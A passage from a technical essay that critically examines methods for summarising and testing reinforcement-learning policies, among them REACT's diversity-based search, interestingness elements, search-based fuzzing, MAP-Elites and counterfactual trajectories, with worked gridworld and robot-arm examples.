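In the worked example, both paths have a fitness of 0.57, although the policy is much more certain on one than on the other. Altmann and colleagues say they are looking for trajectories with low certainty, which they call counterintuitive, because an uncertain policy makes more varied decisions and sometimes fails. But their formula gives a trajectory credit for differing in certainty from the others, whether its certainty is higher or lower. If every trajectory in the set has a certainty of 0.6, a new one at 0.9 gets as much credit as one at 0.3.

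For a well-trained policy, the formula may still favor uncertain runs, as intended. If most runs have a certainty of about 0.95, a new run can be at most 0.05 above them but much further below. For a half-trained policy that is uncertain everywhere, the same formula will tend to pick the runs with high certainty. That seems better than always preferring uncertain runs, since a viewer who sees only those learns little about what the policy has mastered. The formula helps with local diversity in the same way. An agent that stands still has the lowest possible local diversity score, but its run can still enter the summary because it is so unlike the others.

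The entropy test of Huang and colleagues uses the opposite signal. Near-certainty marks a state as critical, so low certainty would indicate that the choice is unimportant.

Both readings can be correct, because low certainty has more than one cause. An agent four cells above and four cells to the left of the target can go right or down with equal success. A policy that gives each move a probability of 0.5 is optimal there but has low certainty. In a cell beside a hole, the same 0.5 could mean that the policy hasn't learned which way is safe. Knowing how the policy was trained helps to distinguish these cases. Altmann and colleagues trained their robot arm with Soft Actor-Critic, which also rewards random behaviour, so low certainty there may often be harmless.

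### Interestingness elements

A summary can also be varied in the kinds of moment it contains. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, look through an agent's recorded history for four kinds of information:

- Frequency. They count how often the agent visited each state and pick out the most and least common ones. Common states show typical play, and rare ones may show where the agent lacks experience.
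- Execution certainty. They compute the entropy of the agent's actions in a state and divide it by the highest value possible, so that 0 means it always took the same action and 1 means it took all of them equally often. With four actions at 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent, the result is 0.12.
- Transition value. A state is a local minimum if its value is no higher than that of any state the agent can reach next, and a local maximum if its value is no lower. They read minima as adverse situations and maxima as favourable ones.
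- Sequences. They search for a likely path from a minimum to a maximum, choosing the end point by its value as well as the path's probability. The result is one longer clip of the agent getting out of trouble.

Frequency and certainty can be measured without a reward, while the other two depend on the agent's value estimates. A minimum in these estimates doesn't always mean the agent is in trouble. A corner of the grid far from the target is a minimum only because every move out of the corner brings the agent closer to the target.

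This measure of certainty also differs from REACT's. Altmann and colleagues use the probabilities of the finished policy, while Sequeira and Gervasio count the actions the agent took, and in their experiment half of the games they counted came from training. A state can therefore look uncertain because the agent experimented there for a long time, even if it now always makes the same move. Sequeira and Gervasio consider this an advantage because it reveals what was hard to learn, but it could mislead a viewer who wants to know how the agent behaves now.

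Within each kind, the method also tries to avoid similar clips. When all k places are full and another candidate arrives, it keeps the k clips for which

(largest distance between two clips) × (smallest distance between two clips)

is greatest. Suppose a summary has three places, and four candidates have positions of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on some scale. Keeping 0, 0.1 and 1 gives 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, and keeping 0, 0.5 and 1 gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, the best available. The smallest distance penalises near-copies, and the largest encourages a wide spread. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, by contrast, compares a new state only with the most similar one in the summary.

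### Eleven summaries of three frogs

Sequeira and Gervasio tested these elements with three Frogger agents. The first was trained well and reached level 4.6 on average. The second saw cars from too far away and became so cautious that it mostly lost lives by running out of moves, reaching level 2. The third received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, twice the reward for getting across. It never jumped onto a log and never left level 1.

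They recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77, who believed that they were watching human players. Each participant saw six of 11 kinds of summary, each showing all three agents side by side. Most summaries had four clips of about five seconds. Some contained a single kind of moment, some were half one extreme and half the other, one had six clips, one for each kind of moment, and one was a single sequence. Participants said where each player spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels, and whether it needed help.

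The table shows how far participants' relative ratings of the three agents differed from the agents' results (levels reached and lives lost per game). A score of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

| Summary | Can reach advanced levels | Needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent moments | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent moments | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
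| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Half minima, half maxima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| One clip of each of six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 |

People who saw typical play accurately judged how far each agent could get, but were poor at identifying which ones needed help. Rare moments had the opposite effect, and a summary with two clips of each worked well for both questions. Adding more variety worsened the results. People judged the agents poorly from the summary with six kinds of moment, even though it was the longest, and were least confident in their answers. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the mixture was confusing, and they note that half its clips showed unusual or uncertain situations, which made the agents look weaker than they were. The single sequence did surprisingly well for one clip, perhaps because it showed how an agent ordinarily played from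 start to finish.

Favourable moments alone were not enough to show how the cautious agent behaved. Participants had a very wrong idea of where it spent its time after watching only maxima (a divergence of 0.70), but were nearly right after watching moments when it was uncertain (0.04).

No summary seemed to reveal what was wrong with the frog that feared water. Participants thought it needed practice everywhere, and Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that its behaviour was too limited for their elements to pick out anything distinctive. Their measure of the need for practice, the number of deaths in each region, may also have contributed. This frog never entered the river, so it never died there, and a participant who correctly said it needed practice on the river would have counted as wrong.

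The study supports mixing common and rare moments, but only 36 to 50 people rated each kind of summary, so small differences between the scores probably mean little. The study provides less evidence about the rule for keeping clips apart, because every summary with several clips used that rule and none that allowed similar clips was tested for comparison.

### What the distance leaves out

To show different stages of the game, Sequeira and Gervasio measured the distance between two Frogger clips by the difference in game score. Two clips of the same jump onto the same log are then far apart if one comes early in the game and the other late. REACT measures distance by position, so it has a similar problem when an agent does the same thing in different places.

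Suppose the whole fifth column of the grid is the target, so the agent can succeed from any row by walking straight right. The set already contains such a walk along row 5. One candidate for addition is the same walk along row 2. The other starts in row 6, goes right as far as the fourth column, and then turns down into a hole in row 7. All three runs cover five cells, counting the hole, and have the same certainty, so only global diversity differs. It is 0.27 for the walk along row 2 and 0.10 for the fall, so REACT would select the walk, even though it repeats a success already in the set.

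Altmann and colleagues argue that even a set of widely spread optimal runs helps a person understand the policy. That is reasonable if the person wants to know whether the policy works everywhere, because ten successes from distant cells are better evidence than ten from the same corner. But if all ten runs show the same strategy, nine of them add nothing for someone looking for different strategies.

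The opposite mistake occurs when different behaviours cover the same positions. An agent can walk around a hole clockwise or anticlockwise. Both runs cross the same eight cells, so the trajectory distance is zero, and if certainty is the same, so is the joint fitness. In the simplest grid, an agent that always takes its most probable action can't do both, because it makes the same move each time it is in a given cell. A policy can do both if it acts at random or the state includes more than position. The mistake is more worrying in driving, where a car that stops at a crossing passes the same points on the road as one that drives straight through. REACT deletes consecutive repeats, so if it compares only positions, the stop disappears.

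A different distance can correct these errors but introduce others. For changes such as a new layout, Altmann and colleagues suggest the Levenshtein distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. Applied to actions, this distance is zero between straight walks in different rows and large between clockwise and anticlockwise routes. But it is also zero between two runs with identical moves, even if one ends at the target and the other in a hole.

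Masood and Doshi-Velez make the choice explicit with a function that selects whether states, actions or both count towards the difference between policies. They line up trajectories step by step, so the difference depends on timing as well as direction. If two walks are identical except that one begins with a wasted step, every later position is misaligned. They also cut the longer trajectory to the length of the shorter one, which could remove a fall at the end.

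Position is even less informative when the state is an image. Ms. Pac-Man can be in the same corner whether the ghosts are chasing her or running away, and the right action differs between the two cases. Comparing pixels doesn't solve this. On a screen of 100 by 100 pixels, a 25-pixel ghost changing colour alters 0.25 per cent of the picture, while a harmless background flicker may alter half of it.

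Altmann and colleagues mention the option of adding the important objects to the position, but this quickly makes local diversity useless. If the target can also be in any of the 81 cells, there are 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations, and the local diversity of a five-cell path drops from 0.06 to 0.0008. With nine bits for each of three dimensions, a robot arm's gripper has about 134 million positions, and a run of 50 steps visits almost none of them. For continuous spaces, Altmann and colleagues' first study divided by the length of the trajectory instead. Exact repeats are rare in such spaces, so almost every step counts as a new position and nearly all trajectories score close to 1. They later advised dividing the space into coarser cells, but someone has to choose the cell size.

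Distance can also be based on what the policy perceives. For the Frogger agents, a state consisted of four entries, each recording the kind of thing visible in one direction, such as a log, water or a car. Two lanes with a car on the left and nothing else nearby are the same state to such an agent, so a clip from the second lane shows no new decision. For neural network policies, Huang and colleagues similarly grouped critical states by the activity in the network's last hidden layer. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IxDRL*, extended their own analysis to deep reinforcement learning, where inputs have many dimensions. Measuring distance by a network's internal activity risks missing the same differences that the policy misses. If a driving policy has never learned to detect pedestrians, its activity may be almost the same whether or not someone is on the road, and a summary based on that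 activity could leave out the scene with the pedestrian as a repeat.

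## Searching for start states that bring out varied behaviour

With a score for how much a run adds to a set, a computer can search for start states that lead to high-scoring runs. REACT does this with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a small population of candidate start states, makes altered copies and combinations of them, and discards the worst. The policy does not change during the search.

### From bits to demonstrations

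In the grid, the search that Altmann and colleagues describe goes as follows:

1. Draw ten start cells at random and let the policy run from each.
2. Score each run with the joint fitness, which adds a run's distance from its nearest neighbour to its difference from other runs in local diversity and certainty.
3. Make new start cells by recombining pairs of existing ones and by mutating others.
4. Let the policy run from the new cells, and score those runs in the same way.
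5. Keep the ten start cells with the highest scores and delete the rest, along with their runs.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 40 generations.

A genetic algorithm usually returns its single best candidate. REACT returns the whole population, because the ten runs that remain are the summary.

Mutation and recombination work on strings of bits, so each start cell is written as 12 bits, six for the row and six for the column. The six row bits represent a number from 0 to 63. The algorithm divides this number by 64, multiplies it by nine and rounds down to get a row from 0 to 8. For example, 101101 is 45, and 45/64 × 9 ≈ 6.3, so the agent starts in row 6.

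A mutation flips one bit at random. Flipping the first bit of 101101 gives 001101, or 13, which moves the start to row 1. Flipping the last bit gives 44, which keeps it in row 6. Across all codes, about 35 per cent of flips leave the start cell unchanged. If the policy always takes its most probable action, those rollouts are wasted because they produce exact copies with a fitness of zero.

Shorter codes would waste fewer mutations, but they make some cells more likely than others. With four bits there are 16 codes for nine rows, so some rows have two codes and others only one. Altmann and colleagues recommend a length at which no state is more than 1.25 times as likely as another, and they report a largest ratio of 1.14 for six bits. That figure compares rows or columns, and the two ratios multiply for cells, so the corner cell in row 0 and column 0 is about 1.31 times as likely as a cell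 in the middle, which is still a small bias.

Recombination cuts two codes at the same place and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. If the cut falls between the row and the column, one parent in row 2, column 7 and another in row 8, column 1 can produce a child in row 2, column 1, far from both. To pick parents, the algorithm draws a few candidates at random and takes the fittest.

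Genetic algorithms usually work better when children resemble good parents, but here a child that behaves like its parent adds almost nothing to the set. Altmann and colleagues therefore chose high rates, 0.75 for recombination and 0.5 for mutation, so that new starts would lie far from old ones. They also tried four other pairs of rates. With little recombination and much mutation, the lengths of the final runs varied hardly more than with random starts. The returns still varied more than with random starts, which sometimes missed the cells from which the agent just stands still.

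### Scores that never change

REACT scores each run once, when it is new, and doesn't update the score afterwards. This gives early runs an advantage because they had fewer neighbours to differ from, which Altmann and colleagues acknowledge when discussing population size. The first run has no neighbours, so its score depends on how the program handles an empty set.

Suppose a summary has room for two runs along a row of nine cells, and each run's score is the distance from its start cell to the nearest other start cell. The first run starts in cell 1 and the second in cell 6, which gives the second a score of 5. A candidate starting in cell 9 is three cells from cell 6, so it scores 3, and the algorithm rejects it because 3 is lower than cell 6's earlier score. Yet cells 1 and 9 would be more spread out than cells 1 and 6. If the algorithm scored all three again, cells 6 and 9 would tie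 at 3, and cell 9 would have an even chance of replacing cell 6.

Fixed scores also affect how to interpret the search's progress. Altmann and colleagues report that fitness rose over the 40 generations and barely changed in the last ten, which they take as a sign of convergence. But the population keeps its ten highest scores and never revises them, so the average could not have fallen. The plateau may partly mean that new candidates could no longer beat scores assigned earlier, against weaker competition.

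The scores still give a lower bound on how much the runs differ. When a run enters the set, its fitness score is no larger than its combined difference from any run already there, so any two runs in the final set differ by at least the score of the later one. If even the lowest score is high, the summary contains no near-copies.

In the same experiment, runs that were close to others in space tended to differ more in local diversity and certainty. Altmann and colleagues take this as a reason to use several terms in the fitness, but selection alone can produce the pattern. A run survives if the sum of its terms is high, so a survivor with a low value on one term must have a high value on another, even if the terms are unrelated among runs in general.

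A larger population doesn't remove the advantage of early members. When Altmann and colleagues increased the population and showed only the best few runs, more new members survived, but the highest-ranked runs stopped changing sooner. They kept the population at ten, partly so that the viewer would also see some less remarkable behaviour.

### Search or enumeration

Each generation needs about 13 new rollouts, eight from recombination (10 × 0.75, rounded up) and five from mutation. Forty generations make 520, and the initial population brings the total to 530. The grid has only 81 start cells, so at least 449 of these rollouts must start from a cell that the search has already tried. One could instead run the policy once from every cell, which takes less than a sixth as many rollouts, and then pick the ten most varied runs without using the simulator again.

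Enumeration would also show how common each kind of behaviour is, which the search doesn't. If the policy acts partly at random, one run per cell isn't enough, but 530 rollouts would still allow six runs from every cell. In this grid, the search is useful as a demonstration of the method, but trying every cell would be a better way to learn about the policy.

Trying every start state becomes less practical as more of the situation varies. If the target can be in any cell other than the agent's, there are 81 × 80 = 6,480 combinations, and 530 rollouts cover at most 8 per cent of them. Adding one movable hole raises the number of combinations to about 512,000. The robot arm's start state is encoded in 54 bits, which allows far too many combinations to try them all.

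Even there, the search should be compared with random sampling. Altmann and colleagues compare REACT with random starts, but their random condition is just the initial population before any search, which uses ten rollouts against REACT's 530. A fairer test would draw 530 random starts and keep the ten best by the same fitness. In the grid, that many draws would miss an average of about 0.1 cells out of 81, so random sampling would be nearly the same as enumeration. Altmann and colleagues expect random sampling to scale poorly to larger spaces. That is plausible, since ten random starts are a tiny sample of 18 quadrillion. But 530 are also a tiny sample, and the preprint doesn't test whether recombining good starts finds varied behaviour faster than drawing more random ones.

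The search takes many more steps for the robot arm, with a population of 30 and 1,000 generations. If the rates of recombination and mutation stayed the same, each generation took 38 rollouts, or about 38,000 in all. At 50 steps each, that is 1.9 million steps, 19 times as many as were used to train the least trained of the three arm policies.

The bachelor's thesis *XGBoost as a Surrogate Model for Testing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Ramai, 2025) describes testing agents with rollouts as computationally intensive and inefficient, and studies a stand-in for the simulator that needs less computation. XGBoost combines many small decision trees into one prediction. It can learn from past runs to estimate how a new one will end, so that the tester runs rollouts only from promising start states. A predictor for REACT would have to estimate more than how a run ends, because REACT's fitness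 depends on the whole path and on the policy's certainty along the way.

### What the search found in the grids

Altmann and colleagues began with a flat grid that has a target but no holes. They stopped training after 35,000 steps, just after the policy began to reach the target reliably. The policy took 16 steps to reach the target from the cell where it started in training, for a return of 34. They then ran the search with ten different random seeds and compared the returns and path lengths of the final runs with those of runs from random starts. They took a wider range to mean greater diversity and a more even spread to mean better coverage.

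Most random starts led to short, successful runs with high returns. REACT's runs covered a wider range of returns, started from more distant cells and included some that never reached the target. REACT's advantage was smaller in the grid with holes. Its runs passed through nearly the whole grid, but their range of returns and lengths was only slightly larger than that of the random runs, which mostly followed direct routes.

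All ten seeds were used to search the same trained policy, so differences between their results show only how much the result depends on luck in the search. Another policy trained for 35,000 steps might fail from other cells, or from none.

A spread of returns is also an unreliable sign of varied behaviour, because returns depend on the distance to the target. According to the PyPI page for *hyphi-gym*, the package that contains these environments, the solution path in its generated grids is n + m − 6 steps long, which is 16 for an 11 by 11 grid. A perfect policy in the flat grid would therefore get a return of 49 from a cell next to the target and 34 from a cell 16 steps away. The returns in a summary of ten such runs could have a range of 15 points even though the policy behaved the same way each time. Failures make the range much wider, but a viewer can't tell from the range alone how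 much of it comes from distance.

For the grid with holes, Altmann and colleagues argue that one can assume the remaining cells would lead to comparable behaviour, since a run that behaved differently would have been included in the summary. This would follow if the fitness captured every difference that matters and the search had found every high-scoring run, but neither is certain. A fall beside a successful path can score as less novel than another success in a distant row, and fixed scores can keep a better candidate out. In a grid of this size, running the policy from the remaining cells would show whether the behaviour is comparable.

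They also describe the policy as robust, because the middle half of the returns in the summary lies above zero. But the algorithm chose these runs for their differences, so their success rate is a poor estimate of the rate across all 81 cells. It could be too low if failures look unusual, or too high if successes vary more than failures.

### A measure called fidelity

The published conference version of REACT added a claim, in its abstract, of "up to 400% increased fidelities". As printed, Altmann and colleagues' formula for fidelity takes the difference between each run's return and the mean size of the returns in the set, and weights it by the run's length. This differs from the usual meaning in research on explanations, where fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the model. Every REACT demonstration is faithful in that usual sense, because it is an actual run of the policy.

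Two imaginary summaries show what this measures. In both, every run lasts five steps, so the length weights make no difference to the comparison.

- The first summary has ten walks to the target from ten different cells. Each returns 45. The mean size is 45 and every difference is zero, so the fidelity is zero.
- The second has five copies of one walk to the target and five copies of one fall into a hole. The returns are 45 and −55, with a mean size of 50. The differences are 5 and 105, for an average of 55.

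The ten different walks show the policy acting from ten start cells, while the copies show it acting from two and reveal that it can fail. Which summary is more useful depends on what the viewer wants to know, but the ten different walks would surely be better for predicting the policy's moves across the grid. They rank last on fidelity because fidelity measures how much the returns differ, and two runs can have equal returns even when everything else about them is different.

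Negative returns also cause a problem. In the preprint's version of the robot arm, the agent loses a point for every step on which the gripper is more than 0.05 from the target, so no return is above zero. If ten runs all return −2, their mean absolute value is 2, and each return differs from it by 4, so the formula would give a positive fidelity to a set with no spread. If all ten return −20, the difference grows to 40, so a uniformly bad policy would seem to have more informative demonstrations than a uniformly good one. Shifting the returns to a positive range first, or using the ordinary mean with the signs kept, would prevent this.

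Fidelity also depends on the scale of the rewards. The PyPI package has its own version of the arm task, with 100 steps instead of 50 and a default reward of 50 for reaching the target. The same movement can therefore have a return of about −2 in one version and a large positive return in the other. Unless the returns are on a common scale, a fidelity of 2 in a grid can't be compared with a fidelity of 1 with a robot arm. Comparing methods on the same policy is safer.

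### Five comparisons

In the extended version of the study, published in *SN Computer Science* in April 2026, Altmann and colleagues compare three ways of choosing start states: REACT's joint fitness, a search that optimises fidelity directly, and random selection. The table gives the fidelity of the resulting sets.

| Policy | REACT | Direct search for fidelity | Random starts |
|---|---|---|---|
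| Flat grid | 0.744 | 0.255 | 0.355 |
| Grid with holes | 2.130 | 0.291 | 1.486 |
| Robot arm, 50,000 training steps | 0.842 | 0.336 | 0.106 |
| Robot arm, 100,000 training steps | 1.373 | 2.487 | 1.681 |
| Robot arm, 150,000 training steps | 0.137 | 0.249 | 0.173 |

REACT's fidelity is about 2.1 times that of random starts in the flat grid and 1.4 times in the grid with holes. For the arm policy with the least training, it is almost eight times as high. For the other two arm policies, REACT does about 20 per cent worse than random starts, which need no search. The evidence for REACT on this measure therefore comes from one arm policy and from the grids, where one could try every start.

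The joint fitness increases the spread of returns in three of the five cases, even though it leaves out the reward. Starts that are far apart in space tend to be at different distances from the target, which probably accounts for part of the gain in the grids. The extended study also reports an optimality gap, which compares returns with the optimum. This comparison would remove the effect of distance only if it used the best possible return from the same start cell, rather than a single optimum for the whole grid.

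The direct search for fidelity is harder to explain, because it scores lower than random starts in both grids. A search that begins with random starts and replaces a run only when it finds one that scores higher should not lower the set's score on the measure it optimises. Chance could explain a small deficit, but hardly a drop from 1.486 to 0.291.

One possible explanation is that the search scores each run separately, while the final fidelity is measured on the whole set. For example, if eight runs return 30 and two return 45, the mean is 33, ignoring length weights. The two runs that return 45 differ from the mean by 12, and the others by only 3. A search that favours large differences will keep the two unusual runs and look for more like them. Each new run improves its own score, but once all ten runs return 45, the differences are zero. Fixed scores would make this worse, because each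 run would keep the high score it got when it was rare.

The joint fitness discourages such crowding because a copy of an existing run scores zero. A direct search could also discourage it by accepting a new run only if it raises the fidelity of the whole set. In the example, the search would accept a third, fourth and fifth run with a return of 45 but reject a sixth, because the set is most spread out when the two returns are equally common.

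This explanation doesn't account for the arm, where the direct search does best on the two policies with more training. Returns there may vary more smoothly with the start state, so a search can find many different values. In the flat grid, successful returns change by one point per step, and a failure can be right next to a success. The table isn't enough to tell these possibilities apart. The returns of the final sets would help, since ten equal returns would suggest crowding.

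Neither version of the study tests the summaries on human viewers, so it is unknown whether a wider spread of returns helps them. Altmann and colleagues say in the preprint that they leave out usefulness because it depends on the task and they want a method for any task. HIGHLIGHTS also works for many tasks, but its designers tested it by asking people to choose between Pac-Man agents. REACT could be tested in a similar way by asking people to predict whether the policy succeeds from a new cell, after watching ten runs from REACT or ten from random starts.

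### Does behaviour vary more with training?

The preprint used the robot arm to compare policies trained for 100,000, 3 million and 5 million steps. In training, the gripper always started at the centre and the target appeared at random within a cube of side 0.3 around it. Under those conditions the three policies had nearly the same returns, about −1.8, −1.7 and −1.6, but the gripper moved about 0.73 with the first policy and only about 0.12 and 0.11 with the others. Someone with only these figures would probably reject the policy with the least training.

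REACT varied both the gripper's starting point and the target. In the resulting runs, policies with more training had more varied returns and a lower median return. The policy with the least training reached its targets fastest, but it moved more and was less precise. The search also found one run of the 3-million-step policy that was very different from the rest. Returns from random starts did not help distinguish the policies. Altmann and colleagues suggest that the longer training had overfitted the policies to starts at the centre.

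Overfitting is a reasonable guess, but the search ran separately for each policy and could choose different starts for each, which makes their returns hard to compare. Returns depend heavily on where a run begins. If the gripper moves 0.05 per step, a run that starts 0.3 from the target spends four steps outside the permitted distance, for a return of −4, while one that starts 0.15 away spends only one, for a return of −1. A policy could therefore get a lower median because its search chose more distant targets. To rule this out, one could run every policy from all 90 starts found by the three searches, which would need only 270 rollouts.

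The extended study seems to show the opposite. REACT's fidelity rises from 0.842 at 50,000 steps to 1.373 at 100,000, then drops to 0.137 at 150,000, so the policy with the most training varies least. Random starts and the direct search also peak at 100,000 steps and are much lower at 150,000. This suggests the drop comes from the policy, or from how fidelity treats its returns, rather than from the search.

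The two results need not conflict. A policy trained for 150,000 steps has had a twentieth as much training as the 3-million-step policy. Returns might vary a great deal while a policy is still learning, less once it works from most starts, and more again when it becomes too specialised. But the experimental set-up also changed between the two versions, and fidelity is a different measure from the range of returns plotted in the preprint, so the results should not be joined into one curve. A single series of policies from 50,000 to 5 million steps, with several training runs at each stage and the same starts for all, would show whether returns follow this pattern.

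### Searching for failures

Software testers use similar searches for a narrower purpose, to find inputs that make a program fail. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2022) applies fuzzing, which repeatedly mutates inputs and checks for crashes, to a policy's start states. It keeps a mutated start state that lowers the total reward or leads to an unfamiliar sequence of states. The second condition resembles REACT's global diversity. It allows the search to keep an unusual run that succeeds, because further mutations of its start state may lead to a failure.

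In the grid, a start two cells from a hole might lead to a detour and a return of 30, while a neighbouring start returns 40. A search guided by reward would keep the first start and mutate it to look for one that leads into the hole. This works well if returns decline gradually as starts get closer to one that fails. If the policy takes the shortest path from every cell except one, the returns of neighbouring cells don't help locate that cell, so the search can find it only by chance.

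*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) adds to the genetic algorithm a machine learning model trained to estimate, from a run's states, how likely the run is to contain a fault. The estimate is used to direct the search towards faulty runs. This method found more faults than random testing did. It also extracts rules that describe the faulty runs more generally than a list of failures would. In the grid, such a rule might be "the agent falls when it starts directly above a hole".

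*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues, 2022) looks for dangerous states without using the policy. It first searches the environment for any run that completes the task. When a path leads to an unavoidable failure, the search backtracks and tries another move, and the states where it backtracked mark the edge of danger. The testers then put the agent into states near that edge and see whether it survives. In the grid, the search would step into a hole, return to the cell before it, and record that cell as a place to test. Unlike HIGHLIGHTS, this method finds the cell even if the agent's value estimates make the hole look safe.

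All three methods need a definition of failure, such as a crash or a fall. REACT doesn't, which helps when nobody knows in advance what would count as odd behaviour. A direct search is better for finding a known danger. For example, the invented policy falls into a hole from eight of its 80 start cells, and ten random starts have about a 67 per cent chance of including at least one of the eight. A search for failures will continue until it finds all eight or reaches its search limit, whereas REACT may stop at one or two if the falls look alike.

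Failures are also useful for training. In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) use test data to train and repair policies. Altmann and colleagues suggest that REACT's start states could also be used for further training. This training changes the policy, so the old summary no longer describes it. The repaired policy may succeed from the eight bad cells and fail from others, and the viewer needs new demonstrations to find out.

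### Keeping the best of each kind

Quality-diversity search is another way to avoid filling a set with copies. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2025) describe these evolutionary algorithms as producing a collection of diverse and high-performing solutions, and name MAP-Elites as a notable example. MAP-Elites divides the possible behaviours into boxes and keeps only the best solution in each. A new solution enters if its box is empty or it performs better than the one already there.

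Researchers normally use the method to evolve new solutions, such as different ways for a robot to walk, which here would mean changing the policy. One could instead keep the policy fixed and treat start states as the solutions. For the grid, the boxes might combine three outcomes (reaching the target, falling into a hole and running out of time) with three ranges of distance between the start and the target (1–5, 6–10 and 11 or more steps), giving nine boxes and at most nine demonstrations. A fall from 12 steps away would go into the box for holes and distant starts, so successes could not displace it from the summary, however many the search found.

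The order in which runs arrive would matter much less than in REACT. A run is compared only with the run already in its box, and its quality score doesn't depend on other runs, so the score doesn't become outdated when the rest of the set changes. If shorter runs score higher, a fall after two steps is kept over a fall after seven in the same box, whichever came first.

The designer has to choose a measure of quality, and the usual one, a high return, makes little sense for showing failures. In a box of falls, it would select the quickest one, since the agent loses a point for each step. A viewer might learn more from the most typical fall, or from one in which the policy was highly certain of the fatal move. The choice of boxes matters even more. With the nine boxes above, the search keeps only one of two falls from similar distances, even if the agent walked into one hole because it took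 a short cut and into the other because it turned the wrong way. Adding boxes for different holes would keep both falls but make the summary longer.

Mitsides and colleagues point out that MAP-Elites relies on random mutations, which limits its ability to evolve solutions with many dimensions. This is a serious problem for a neural network with thousands of weights, but it should matter much less for a start cell with 12 bits or for the robot arm with six numbers.

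An empty box can also be useful to a tester. If hundreds of starts within five steps of the target have produced no falls, falls from there are probably rare, provided the starts were spread throughout that area. REACT's list of ten runs has no empty places, so a viewer can't tell which kinds of behaviour the search looked for but didn't find.

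## Showing behaviour in situations not met in training

In the grid, the agent could really be in any free cell, so a search can start the policy from any of them. Richer environments have many states that one can specify but that never occur, and a demonstration from such a state may mislead a viewer. Recordings from training avoid this problem but leave out the new situations that the policy will meet in use.

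The probability of a trajectory τ shows where those new situations come from:

p(τ) = μ(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …

The policy π doesn't change after training, so a distribution shift must come from the start-state distribution μ, the environment's responses P, or both. Even a small change in μ can replace almost every trajectory. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that always started in the top-left of several connected rooms and learned to head straight for its goal. None of its runs enters the top-right room, so they don't show what the agent would do if it later started there. Training adjusted the network only on states the agent visited, so the agent's behaviour elsewhere depends on how the network happens to generalise.

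### Reachable states

Starting the agent in random states can show how it behaves in unfamiliar situations, but some of those situations could never occur. Suppose a locked door separates two rooms, and the agent starts in the first room, where it can pick up the key. The state consists of which room the agent is in, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. If the agent can't drop the key and the door stays open once unlocked, only four of them can occur. A random draw would therefore start half the demonstrations in impossible states, such as the agent standing in the second room behind a locked door without the key. A viewer who sees the agent wander aimlessly there may count it as a fault, although it could never happen.

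Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define reachability with a small threshold probability α. They divide the valid states of an environment into three sets:

- On-policy states are those that the agent visits with a probability above α when it follows its own policy from a training start.
- Off-policy states are those that some other policy would visit with a probability above α, but the agent's own policy does not.
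- Unreachable states are those that no policy visits with a probability above α.

A state is valid if the environment's rules define what can happen next, so a random pattern of pixels is not a valid state of a video game. In the example with the door, suppose the policy picks up the key but never unlocks the door. The two states with the agent in the first room and the door closed are on-policy, the two that occur after unlocking are off-policy, and the other four are unreachable.

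The agent may have met an off-policy state during training, when it tried many actions that it no longer takes. An evaluator without the training records can't tell whether it did. Witty and colleagues therefore regard unreachable states as the stronger test of whether a policy generalises.

Which states an agent can reach also depends on its environment. If someone leaves the door open in the building where the agent will work, the agent can enter the second room without the key. A tester who excludes every state the agent cannot reach in the training simulator would miss that situation. The states that matter for predicting behaviour in use are those the agent can reach once deployed, and the training simulator is only a guide to them.

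### Walking the agent somewhere new

Frost and colleagues reach new states by letting a second policy, the explorer, take over for a while:

1. Run the trained policy in the training environment and pause it at a random point.
2. Let the explorer choose the agent's actions for a fixed number of steps.
3. Hand control back to the trained policy for the rest of the run.
4. Show the viewer what the trained policy does from there.

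The explorer uses only valid actions, so it reaches only states that are possible in the training environment. Frost and colleagues call the state at the handover counterfactual because the demonstration shows what the policy would do if it had gone there. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes another kind of counterfactual method, which starts from one decision and looks for a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently. It notes that researchers have so far applied such methods only in simple environments such as gridworlds and Atari games.

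Ideally, the handover states would have the same distribution as the start states the agent will meet in use. If the environment also responds the same way, every term in the formula for p(τ) matches, and the demonstrations are a fair sample of future behaviour. Nobody knows the future start states exactly, so Frost and colleagues assume that all reachable states are equally likely. With four rooms of equal size, ten demonstrations will then include an average of 2.5 from each room and miss any given room about 6 per cent of the time. Someone who knows the agent will start in the top-right room could start all ten there. Frost and colleagues recommend using such knowledge where it exists, for example by exploring only within a certain distance of the training states.

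The uniform assumption is reasonable for four small rooms but much less so for driving. Requiring states to be reachable excludes impossible situations but still allows very unlikely ones. A car can reach a field or a ditch by valid steering, and the assumption gives these states the same weight as any other. If roads cover 2 per cent of the map and starts are drawn uniformly from all of it, ten demonstrations have only about an 18 per cent chance of including at least one that starts on a road.

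Finding a good explorer is also difficult, because random moves tend to keep the agent near where it began. In open space, the typical distance from the start after n random moves is √n, so 20 moves take the agent about 4.5 cells away and 100 moves take it 10. Frost and colleagues mention algorithms that learn to spread an agent's visits evenly, but for their study they hard-coded an explorer that picks a free cell at random and walks there. This let them test whether varied states help viewers without also testing how well an explorer learns.

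However, the walk is unnecessary when the explorer already has a list of every reachable cell. If the policy reacts only to the current state, placing the agent directly in the same cells would produce the same demonstrations. The method's main attraction is that it could find valid states where nobody can list them, but the study doesn't test this.

### Five kinds of shift

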